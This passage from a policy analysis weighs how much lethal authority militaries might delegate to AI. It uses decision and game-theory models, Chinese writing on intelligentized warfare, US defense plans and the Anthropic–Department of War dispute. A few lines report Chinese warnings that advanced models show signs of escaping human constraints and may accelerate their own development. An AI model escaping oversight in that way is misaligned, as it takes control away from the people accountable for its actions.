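The claim about token reviewers is a special case of this model. If the reviewer catches nothing, q equals p, the right side is zero, and any harmful delay is wasted. But the reviewer in the example above, who catches only one in four of the machine's errors, is worth waiting for whenever the loss from an error exceeds 2,000. Token review is worse than none if it catches nothing or if errors do little harm. The Cipher Brief author concedes that a quick check for obvious absurdities is "genuinely valuable".

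The inequality also favours delegation when machines are better than people, so that p is lower than q, even if there is time for a person to decide. Kendall made this argument in July 2026. *Let the AI do it* (Military Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that when AI is "doing a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", it should be allowed to decide, but "you got to be confident of that". His argument rests on accuracy, so testing could settle it regardless of how fast the enemy is.

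So far *p* has been fixed, but in practice it should rise with scope, since a system with more options has more ways to go wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off in civilian software: wider action rights save the owner some monitoring but increase the losses from bad actions. Suppose a narrow agent with one kind of response has an error gap (p − q) of 0.005, and a wide agent with many has a gap of 0.02. An error causes a loss of 1,000, and the delay is still 5 minutes. The narrow agent has permission to act in 80 per cent of cases and refers the rest to the officer. The table gives the average loss per case as the enemy speeds up and waiting causes greater losses.

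| Cost of a minute's wait (*c*) | Officer decides every case | Wide agent decides every case | Narrow agent decides 80%, officer the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 6 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 24 |

The wide agent's cost is 20 in every row. A faster enemy raises *c* but does not lower *p*, so the wide agent makes just as many mistakes and looks better only because waiting has become worse. In the middle row it does much better than the officer but worse than the narrow agent. It has the lowest cost only in the last row, where *c* is very high and the narrow permission still leaves a fifth of cases uncovered. If better rules covered 90 per cent of cases, the narrow agent's cost in that row would fall to 14.5, below the wide agent's.

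Speed therefore supports wide authority only when combined with gaps in the rules, which is premise 4. The model favors the wide agent by holding *L* constant, since an agent with more means can usually do more damage per error. If each of its errors caused a loss of 10,000, its loss per case would be 200, and even the slow officer would be the better choice in every row.

### Delegation in economics

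Economists have worked on a related problem since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström studied how much freedom a boss should give a subordinate who knows more than the boss but has slightly different goals. In the approach that grew out of his *On The Theory of Delegation*, the boss decides which choices are permitted and the subordinate chooses freely among them.

An invented example shows why a limit helps even when delegation is right. A raid may require any number of interceptors from 0 to 100, all equally likely. The machine can detect the raid and calculate the number required. Without a cap, it fires 10 more than its commander would. Harm is the square of the difference between the number fired and the number she would have wanted. If she orders 50 without seeing the raid, the average harm is 833. If she lets the machine choose, the average is 100. If she lets it choose but caps it at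 90, the average falls to about 87.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a boss does better to delegate to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for advice and then decide, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto typically leaves her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This gives some independent support to the complaint about token review, although his model does not include delay. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, worked out the best set of decisions to permit, which is a simple range when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

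These results apply to weapons only in part, for two reasons. The boss delegates because the subordinate knows more, whereas premises 2 and 3 concern time. She also knows how the subordinate's preferences differ from hers, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls an unrealistic assumption for AI. In the interceptor example, a machine that overfired by 40 instead of 10 would cause an average harm of 1,600 if left to choose freely, which is worse than the commander's blind guess of 50. A commander who does not know which machine she has cannot tell where to put the cap, or whether to delegate at all.

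### Two states choosing at once

The models above treat the enemy's behaviour as given. Premise 1 is a prediction about that behaviour, but the enemy is also predicting what the defender will do. A game between two states captures this. Each state chooses narrow or wide authority for its military AI, and either choice allows the state's machines to act fast.

Suppose each state receives 4 points if both keep authority narrow. A state that grants wide authority loses 2 points to accidents and unintended clashes, so each receives 2 if both go wide. A narrow state that faces a wide one receives 0. The payoff to a wide state that faces a narrow one depends on how much military advantage wide authority brings. The table shows what a state receives if that advantage is worth 1 point and if it is worth 3.

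| This state | Its rival | Payoff if the advantage is 1 (stag hunt) | Payoff if the advantage is 3 (prisoner's dilemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | 4 | 4 |
| Wide | Narrow | 3 | 5 |
| Wide | Wide | 2 | 2 |
| Narrow | Wide | 0 | 0 |

With the small advantage, the game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare alone. Mutual restraint is stable because a state whose rival stays narrow gets 4 by staying narrow and 3 by going wide. Mutual breadth is also stable because a state whose rival goes wide gets 2 by going wide and 0 by staying narrow. A state should stay narrow if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above two-thirds.

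With the large advantage, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Wide authority gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does: 5 instead of 4 if the rival keeps authority narrow, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival widens it. Both states therefore choose wide authority and receive 2, although each would have received 4 if both had kept authority narrow.

Which game the states are in depends on premises 2, 4 and 5. Premises 2 and 4 determine the size of the advantage, because a wide force gains little over a fast narrow one unless the narrow force's rules fail. Premise 5 is that this advantage, or the loss it prevents, outweighs the errors. Premise 3 does not distinguish the games, because the machines act without review in both. Premise 1 is correct in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, belief in premise 1 can make it true, because a state that holds this belief will grant wide authority,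 which gives its rival a reason to do the same.

Fast narrow defences also change the payoffs in the stag hunt. If they raise the payoff for a narrow state facing a wide one from 0 to 1, restraint makes sense whenever the rival is more likely than not to show restraint too. If they raise it above 2, a state should stay narrow whatever its rival does.

Writers disagree about which game applies to AI in general. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing language models, treats a negotiation over lethal autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes work by Katzke and Futerman, who argue that the race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, because racing raises the risk of great-power war and loss of control for everyone. Their argument would apply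 to delegated military authority only if the harm from its errors were similarly shared or similarly large.

The two states struggle to trust each other because neither can easily see what the other has permitted, and a commander can widen a permission without changing the hardware. Hill and Gerras want the United States to build these weapons before negotiating controls on them, since "there is no seat at the arms control table without arms". In a stag hunt, building first would make the rival think the United States is less likely to keep its own permissions narrow.

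## Chinese writing on intelligentized warfare

The adversary in premise 1 is usually China, and Chinese officers have written extensively about how they expect machines to fight. Most of them expect people to stay in command while machines do much of the fighting. A smaller group expects machines to replace people entirely, and many specialists worry that machines will start or widen an unwanted war.

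These writings are opinions, not orders. As Bresnick noted in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had published no official guidance on how they would fight with AI. Anyone testing premise 1 therefore has to piece together an answer from official plans, articles, purchases and weapons.

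### From mechanized to intelligentized warfare

Chinese theorists divide modern warfare into three stages. In mechanized warfare, which covered much of the twentieth century, machines replaced muscle power, and militaries competed over the range and mobility of their tanks, ships and aircraft. In informatized warfare, which began in the 1990s, networks joined these platforms together, and the advantage went to the side that could gather information and deny it to the enemy. In the third stage, intelligentized warfare, AI is the main source of advantage.

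*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), written for the American research organisation CNA, surveys 52 articles from the Chinese press. On their reading, information systems help people do their work, while intelligentized systems take over some of it. For example, an officer in an informatized missile battery might see a distant aircraft's radar picture on her screen and choose a target. In an intelligentized battery, software would combine many such pictures, rank the targets and either recommend a shot or fire.

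Chinese military writing on intelligentized warfare predates official support for it. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that Pang Hongliang, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, had published a book on the subject in the early 2000s. In August 2016 the Joint Staff Department of the Communist Party's Central Military Commission wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that the PLA should use AI in operational command. The government's AI development plan of July 2017 included support for command decisions and military equipment. Xi Jinping told the Party Congress on 18 October 2017 that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The 2019 defence white paper and the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 repeated the goal.

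These documents are the most authoritative Chinese sources, and they make clear that the leadership wants military AI, but they don't specify who decides to fire. The PLA could claim to be following them even if it used AI mainly to schedule repairs and sort satellite images. The PLA's official 2011 dictionary is more relevant because it defines an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. Like the American definition of an autonomous weapon, it describes what a machine does but not when a commander may use it.

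Even the shift to the third stage was incomplete at the end of 2024. Chai and Hsieh (2024), writing at a Taiwanese defence institute, said in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* that the PLA might change its strategic guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones. They also expected American technology restrictions and other factors to keep China behind in military AI in the short term.

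### The battlefield singularity

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. PLA institutions held high-level seminars on the match. Three days after it ended, Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College in Nanjing published an article on the PLA's news site about how AI would change the rules of war. He predicted that combat would get faster until it reached a "singularity", where the human brain could no longer cope with the changing situation. He wrote that commanders "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines", in the translation Scharre gives in *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*.

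Kania made the phrase "battlefield singularity" known to English readers. She explained that, on this view, commanders would keep ultimate authority, with a human on the loop, but would not be involved in each combat decision. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people would plan, administer and command. Chen's forecast is therefore milder than the phrase suggests. Machines could do most of the fighting by making thousands of small choices, such as which interceptor should meet which drone, while a commander kept the few that determine the course of a war.

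Chen presented the handover as something speed would force on commanders, not as something to be desired. Others in the PLA were keener on the technology. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology work, warned that "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Kania saw a tendency towards "perhaps irrational enthusiasm", though she also found PLA authors who cautioned that AI was not all-powerful. The enthusiasts hoped to gain a lead over the United States and thought faster machines would provide it. Some accepted less human control to get it.

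Chinese writers also support the forecast with figures. A commentator in PLA Daily (2021), the military's main newspaper, put the decision loop at about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, drones could find and strike a target almost at once. The commentator concluded that decisions based on commanders' experience alone had become too slow.

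The numbers presumably measure the time from finding a target to hitting it. Better sensors and communications cut that time by a factor of about 430 from 1991 to 2003, while people still approved the air strikes. The trend can't simply continue, since a person needs at least a few seconds to decide, but most of the gain so far came without taking anyone out of the loop. AlphaGo is also weak evidence for the singularity, because Go players take turns and the program won by choosing better moves rather than by moving sooner.

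Chen's article is good evidence that Chinese officers could openly discuss taking people out of the loop, but not that the PLA had adopted the idea. Chen taught at a command college and had no evident power over budgets or orders. Kania doubted that the PLA had reached a consensus on the idea and did not expect an imminent move to full autonomy.

### Command by people, execution by machines

The more common view in Chinese military writing is that people will command and machines will execute. Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed 52 articles, 34 of which mentioned cooperation between people and machines. Most authors expected people to stay in command, especially of strategy, but to have only limited control over machines in tactical combat. A minority thought the speed and complexity of war would eventually leave no role for people. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Military as Seen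 by the PLA* (Iida 2020), a Japanese study, similarly describes uncrewed systems fighting at the front while people move to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns.

Some of the writers who would keep people in charge draw on Marx and Mao, who taught that people, not weapons, decide wars. Others argue that war is an attempt to influence human enemies, or that machines lack the creativity to surprise them. It is hard to know how sincere these arguments are, because *PLA Daily* published 69 per cent of the sample and its contributors have good reason to repeat Party teaching. Still, the teaching may matter whether or not contributors believe it, because officers who want to give machines wide authority would have to argue against it.

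Several of the articles, written between 2017 and 2020, describe AI as able to solve problems only within a set range and unable to deal with new situations. That description is now outdated, because today's agents handle many tasks that nobody specified in advance. An author who favored human command only because AI was inflexible would have less reason to do so now.

The formula "people command, machines execute" doesn't specify how broad the machines' authority is or how long it lasts. Suppose a general orders a drone swarm to suppress the air defences around a port. She might give it a list of six radars and two hours, or let it spend a month attacking anything it links to the defences. Both orders fit the formula, which rules out machines choosing their own war aims but little else.

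The PLA's habits of command may restrict machines more than the formula does. Kania describes a centralised force whose senior officers use modern communications to direct units several levels below them, known as "skip-echelon command". These officers might welcome AI as a way around subordinates they distrust, or they might refuse to give a machine decisions they wouldn't leave to a colonel. The Party also worries about AI making politically unacceptable statements. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent took down two chatbots after they criticised the Party.

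Both reactions favour tight instructions, as does the fear of coups discussed earlier. As Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, centralisation could hold back even AI that only advises, because its value depends on someone being free to act on the advice.

Some Chinese specialists make an argument close to premise 4. They write that jamming can cut drone links, that satellite connections are slow, and that underwater vehicles can barely communicate. One group concludes that such vehicles need more autonomy. Another would rather spend the money on sturdier networks so that commanders can keep sending instructions. Even the first group need not want to give the vehicles broad authority, since an underwater vehicle that loses contact can still be limited to a short list of targets.

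### Chinese warnings about escalation

Chinese specialists also worry about how machines would use the authority delegated to them. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future war. Nearly every article that dealt with escalation predicted that AI would make it harder to control. Most of the articles' authors worked for the PLA or defence industry organisations.

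Scholars at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expected large-scale military use of AI to make crises more uncertain and harder to control, possibly to the point of war. Scholars affiliated with the air force wrote that AI would "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises. The articles suggest several ways this could happen. Faster operations leave leaders less time to work out what the other side intends. A system whose reasoning nobody can follow may do something unexpected that an enemy takes as deliberate. Governments in a hurry may also field weapons they haven't properly tested.

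A commander may not know whether a cyber attacker has already tampered with her systems, so if her AI behaves oddly, she can't easily tell an attack from a fault. Some of the scholars fear that intrusions into nuclear command systems could cause a nuclear crisis in this way.

The warnings clash with official thinking. PLA theorists hold that skilled leaders can control escalation and even benefit from a crisis, and the 2020 edition of the PLA's *Science of Military Strategy* emphasizes escalation control. That confidence looks misplaced if machines make a crisis harder to manage. But Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its guidance.

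Not all Chinese scholars agree with the warnings. Jia and Wang (2020), in *The Influence of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance*, accept that AI speeds up Boyd's loop, but argue that it helps preserve a fragile balance by strengthening great powers' conventional deterrence without upsetting nuclear stability. Their argument assumes that AI is a tool that processes data according to clear rules, which is a much safer assumption for an automatic gun than for an agent with a delegated objective.

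The roadblocks study also found more ordinary fears. Bresnick read 130 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. These articles raised concerns about attacks on civilians and friendly troops, and about tests that could never cover every situation in a war. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59. The authors were writing in Chinese for other specialists, so they had little reason to shape their arguments for foreigners. But many had no access to secret programmes, and censorship may have kept out articles that departed further from the official line. Bresnick also counted some recommendations as admissions of weakness, which is reasonable but uncertain, since an author can recommend better sensors without thinking the present ones are bad.

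Recent Chinese statements address AI risks beyond weapons. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers have raised. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Beijing's AI safety framework warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own development. A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Ten years earlier, the same journal had published the Joint Staff Department's call for AI in command.

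An essay in *Qiushi* is better evidence of what the Party leadership accepts than an officer's column in *PLA Daily*, but this one is about AI in general and gives the PLA no instructions about weapons. Enthusiasm for military AI has continued alongside the warnings. Sun (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Technology, a Powerful Weapon for Strengthening the Military*, calls the technology an important pillar of the effort to raise the armed forces' ability to win. The Party could fear runaway AI and still want many fast weapons if it believed it could control them.

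### What the PLA has bought and shown

Purchases are better evidence of intentions than articles, because they cost money. According to Bresnick's summary of earlier CSET research, the PLA was buying AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, predictive maintenance, navigation and target recognition. Most of these uses do not hand the decision to fire to AI. Target recognition might, because the same software can mark a tank on an analyst's screen or guide a munition to it, and a contract seldom shows which use is intended. Public purchases also don't show everything. According to CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, the PLA prefers to keep its technical capabilities secret, and most analyses of military AI concentrate on what states hope to do.

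The PLA has also worked on software for commanders. By December 2015, a team under Liu Zhong at the National University of Defense Technology had finished a rapid planning system, which some units received, at least as an experiment. Chinese reports praised it as an "external brain" for the commander. In September 2017, an AI program called CASIA-Prophet beat teams of human players 7 to 1 in a national war-gaming final. Public accounts describe Liu's system as advising officers and CASIA-Prophet as playing a game, though systems like these could eventually give orders.

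The autonomy of Chinese weapons is hard to judge from displays and advertising. The maker of the TYW-1, an export drone, says it can take off, land, and track and attack targets with very little human help, but exporters have an obvious incentive to overstate autonomy. Chinese swarm displays show drones coordinating their flight, but not who would approve an attack. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that weapons advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" built on China's existing strengths in uncrewed systems and missiles, and that outsiders could hardly tell how sophisticated they were.

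In a narrow sense, the premise has been true for decades. Israel sold China the radar-hunting Harpy in the 1990s, and Chinese warships carry automatic close-in guns comparable to Phalanx. But none of these weapons has wide scope, and there is no public evidence that the PLA has given any system broad standing authority to choose targets, places and means. The best evidence would be the PLA's rules of engagement, which are secret.

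### Mirror-imaging

Intelligence analysts use the term mirror-imaging for the mistake of assuming that an opponent thinks as they do. American and Chinese writers on military AI are especially prone to it because they read each other closely and draw on each other's speculation.

PLA researchers learned much of their vocabulary from the United States. Kania found that they had borrowed the distinction between people in the loop and people on the loop, often without defining the terms. They tracked the Pentagon's Third Offset, a 2010s strategy for regaining a technological lead, and feared a "generational gap" between the two militaries. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, a specialist in war games, studied Deep Green, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in the 2000s. Its software was meant to generate and compare plans fast enough to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision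 cycle". Deep Green advised commanders rather than replacing them, so it did not prove that Americans would automate command. All but the last of the wars in *PLA Daily*'s list of shrinking decision loops were also American-led.

American readers did much the same with Chen's article. Kania attributed the singularity to "certain PLA thinkers", although her endnotes for the passage cite only Chen. The National Interest's *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare* quoted her sentence under a headline that ended "Humans Are Obsolete". Shephard Media's *China's AI revolution threatens US* introduced her report by suggesting that Chinese AI could "effectively destroy the American military by 2030". Researchers at CNAS (2021) more carefully treated the singularity and the American idea of hyperwar as parallel hypotheses, both dangerous for international stability.

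The retellings can make one article look like several pieces of evidence. In an invented example, an analyst thinks it equally likely that the PLA does or does not plan to take people out of the loop. She judges that an article like Chen's is 1.2 times as likely to appear if the PLA has such a plan. Reading the article should raise her estimate from 50 to about 55 per cent. If she then reads four retellings and counts each as independent, she will reach about 71 per cent (odds of 1.2⁵, or 2.5 to 1), although the retellings add no new evidence. A Chinese analyst who reads about hyperwar can make the same mistake.

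On Lawfare's podcast, Bresnick said that Americans worry about China catching up, while the Chinese worry that they are still behind and that the gap may be growing. These fears are inconsistent, but each gives the side that holds it a reason to automate, even if the fear is mistaken, as in the stag hunt described earlier.

Mirror-imaging can also give false comfort, as when an American officer reads Chinese warnings about untested weapons, recognises her own doubts and assumes that Chinese generals share them. Kania thought the PLA could be less reluctant than the US military to take people out of the loop, partly because it has often treated international law as a tool of "legal warfare" rather than a limit on itself. Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought the ethical worries of Chinese authors showed some openness to talks, but noted that at the United Nations China supported only limited controls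 on autonomous weapons.

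## US planning from the Third Offset to the Autonomous Warfare Command

In a speech at CNAS on 14 December 2015, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, predicted that authoritarian rulers who distrust their own people "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" in war. CNAS published the speech as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). As evidence, he said the Soviet Union had planned a completely automated network to connect its sensors to its missiles. The Chinese articles described above support his prediction only in part, since most of the writers want people to keep command.

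Work's plan, which officials called the Third Offset, was for the United States to compete by using machines to make its people more effective. Over the next decade, the Pentagon focused less on how people and machines should divide tasks and more on how many machines it could field and how soon.

### The Third Offset

An offset strategy uses technology and new ways of fighting to make up for an opponent's advantages. The United States adopted its first in the 1950s, when it relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to deter a larger Soviet army in Europe. The second began in the 1970s, after the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons, and relied on precision-guided conventional munitions. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched the Third Offset in November 2014, when Russia and China were acquiring precision-guided munitions of their own.

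The first offset also affected who could decide to use force. Work said that once engineers had shrunk a nuclear warhead to about the size of a football, the Army planned to let battalion commanders fire it, which he called "a scary thought".

Work described five building blocks for the third offset:

- learning systems, which would warn of attacks, sort satellite images and respond where people are too slow
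- human-machine collaboration, in which a machine helps a person decide, as the F-35 pilot's helmet does by merging data from all round the aircraft into one display
- assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics for infantry
- human-machine combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles fight together, as the Apache helicopter does with the Gray Eagle drone
- semi-autonomous weapons that share data over a network and can withstand jamming and cyberattack

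Work's example of how these would fit together was a salvo of seven missiles fired at a group of warships. One missile flies high and watches how the ships defend themselves. If it detects something new, it reports it to a learning system, which suggests a response. The mission commander then approves the change and updates the software of the next seven missiles. The force adapts between salvos, but no missile gets a wider choice of targets. He admitted that many people in the department doubted they could protect such a network from attack.

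### Work's rule

Work stated his rule on delegation most clearly at a *Washington Post* forum on 30 March 2016. "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision," he said. He allowed an exception only for "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare" (Pellerin, 2016, *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War*).

This rule about tempo sets a condition for letting a machine act alone, but doesn't limit how long the machine may do so or how much it may choose. Most of the limits come from Work's examples in the December speech. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, calculates where each one will land and ignores those heading for open ground. Two DARPA programmes dealt with unfamiliar enemy signals. Previously, a crew would record such a signal and bring it home, and engineers might find a countermeasure some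 time later. The new software would find one during the flight. It would therefore have some choice of method, but its goal would be to defeat the signal it had encountered.

In all these cases the machine acts against a rocket, a signal or a hostile program rather than directly against people. It is unclear whether Work meant the exception to go further. Pellerin's report puts the word "such", which ties the exception to lethal authority, in square brackets, so Work may not have said it. On a strict reading, the rule would forbid an automatic ship's gun from firing at a crewed aircraft, though the Navy had owned guns that could do this for more than thirty years.

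The exception also grows without anyone rewriting it, because faster attacks leave people unable to react to more events. William Roper, who ran the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, told Breaking Defense that it was "scary" that AI reaction times might keep shortening until people could no longer keep up. Under Work's rule, though, each newly fast threat would justify only a machine's response to that threat, and even many such permissions would fall far short of a general instruction to win the battle. Work said that the aim was to accelerate human control, not to replace it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

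### Centaurs

Work drew part of his case for teams of people and machines from chess. Freedberg (2015) noted in *Centaur Army* that chess players call such a team a centaur. Work's favourite example was a 2005 freestyle tournament, an online event whose entrants could combine people and computers however they liked. Two amateurs with three personal computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the amateurs' method of consulting several programs, comparing the answers and looking harder where they differed.

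Work's example was accurate when he used it but out of date about two years later. Judging by the few tournaments available, mixed teams of people and engines (chess programs) kept their lead over engines alone for roughly a decade. They still did better than unaided engines in a large online event in 2014, but an engine playing alone won a comparable event in 2017. Engines have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

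This is a good reason to doubt that adding a person always improves a machine. Human players contributed better moves until engines could find better moves without help. The same could happen in any military task with a clear measure of success, such as assigning interceptors to missiles. The 2005 result also didn't show that a person helps in a five-second engagement, because the players had minutes to consult their machines.

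The chess analogy is weaker as an argument against a human veto in war. Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 of a machine's proposed strikes and overrules 100, 40 of them rightly and 60 wrongly. In chess, where every mistake counts towards the same result, a player with that record should stop overruling the engine. But if each of the officer's 40 correct refusals saves a friendly patrol, and each of the 60 wrong ones lets a supply lorry escape, she should keep her veto. A chess engine also has a given goal and complete information about the board, while in war people disagree about the goal and much of the information is hidden.

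The example of chess does not support giving an AI wide scope. The strongest engine may only make one legal move at a time with its own pieces, and its skill is a reason to let it choose those moves on its own.

### From the AI commission to Replicator

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, with Work as his deputy. In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners urged the Pentagon to be ready for AI-enabled war by 2025. They argued that people could not keep up with drone swarms, missiles or cyberattacks without help from AI. They also opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and held that such weapons could be lawful if a commander or operator authorised their use and the military had designed and tested them properly. They wanted a clear public commitment that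 only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

The commission's standard omits the speed condition in Work's rule. In 2016 he would have let a machine decide alone only if events moved too fast for people to react. Under the standard, a commander's authorisation is enough, even if there is plenty of time. Work's reasons had changed too. In January 2021 he said there was a moral imperative at least to explore whether autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than people. This argument, like Kendall's later one, depends on accuracy, so it would apply even against a slow enemy.

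In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She wanted to counter China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops with machines that commanders could accept losing. Hicks said that a person would always be responsible for the use of force, and she left Directive 3000.09 in place. One of the first weapons chosen was the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition whose operator picks the target on a video feed. Buying a thousand of them instead of a hundred does not delegate more decisions to each one. If the error rate stays the same, it should produce about ten times as many mistakes of the same kinds.

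Replicator missed its target. When the deadline passed in August 2025, news reports put deliveries in the hundreds.

### The January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wanted the whole department to move faster. His memorandum of 9 January, published as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), ordered an "AI-first" force. He named seven projects, each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months.

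Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", but he presumably meant what researchers mean by it, which is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.

Speed in this passage mostly means speed of adoption. Hegseth wanted officials to measure how quickly the department deploys and improves software, and he wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A headquarters could meet that deadline and still require an officer to approve every target the model proposed. Phalanx, by contrast, took years to develop but reacts in about a second.

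Hegseth's ranking of the two risks extends the earlier comparison of harms from minutes of waiting to months of procurement. But the harm from an error depends on what a system is allowed to do. A misaligned scheduling assistant might send a lorry to the wrong depot, while the same fault in an agent that picks targets might kill allied soldiers. One ranking is unlikely to be right for both, unless falling behind is so disastrous that it outweighs any error. Hegseth assumed that it is (premise 5) but did not argue for it.

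Faster adoption can also widen what a system does in practice, since a more capable model can take more kinds of action under the same order. The 30-day target would leave commanders little time to reconsider their orders before each new model arrived. If an approved weapon ran on a commercial model, the target would also be hard to reconcile with the repeat reviews under Directive 3000.09.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. He told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not found in statute. The directive is departmental policy, so the board could arguably waive parts of it, although Hegseth did not mention the directive or human judgment in the memorandum. If Congress passes the Senate committee's draft described earlier, some of the directive's safeguards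 would become law, and the board could not waive them.

Two of the seven projects bear most directly on delegation. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI, and to expand those that work. Hegseth did not specify how a swarm would make decisions. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". "Decision support" suggests agents that advise, like the staff-planning agent in the earlier table. "Execution" could mean agents that carry out strikes, and an agent that did both would have broad goals and lethal means. The public description does not specify which roles the agents will have.

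A third project, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulation and feed the results back into development and operations. Chess engines got much of their strength from playing enormous numbers of practice games. Good simulations might give military AI some of the same practice, but only against the kinds of enemies the designers imagined.

The memorandum also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Suppliers could then no longer forbid a military use that the law allows. This removes a limit from outside the chain of command, leaving those set by law and by the department's own policies, which it can change. The clause does not itself authorise a machine to do anything, since a commander may still give an agent narrow orders.

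### The dispute with Anthropic

The clause brought the department into conflict with Anthropic, which was already supplying its Claude AI models to the military. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person in the loop. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run them and that proper guardrails do not exist. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* covers a podcast interview in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond. He said an operator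 might be unable to pick it out by eye, while an autonomous counterattack in space would carry little risk. By his account, Anthropic offered exceptions for this case and for a drone swarm, and he replied that he could not predict every use for the next 20 years. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco set one aside, calling the government's evidence "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department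 of War*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

Michael's examples make a good case for fast authority. In the one he gave Pirate Wires, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base full of sleeping soldiers, and a laser shoots them down. But both examples involve a known kind of target, a known place and a single response, so a narrow permission would cover them. A 90-second window also probably doesn't rule out a human veto. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems leave their supervisors a few seconds to step in. Michael's better point is that a supervisor might still be unable to judge the target in that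 time.

He justified the broad clause differently, arguing that nobody can list all future uses in advance. This resembles premise 4, but a contract may last for years and take months to renegotiate, whereas a commander can set new limits for each mission. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the related argument that the military cannot plan with confidence if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Both arguments support letting the department, rather than its suppliers, set the limits, but neither supports making those limits loose. Amodei's main objection may not last, since he based it on the reliability of today's models.

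### The Autonomous Warfare Command

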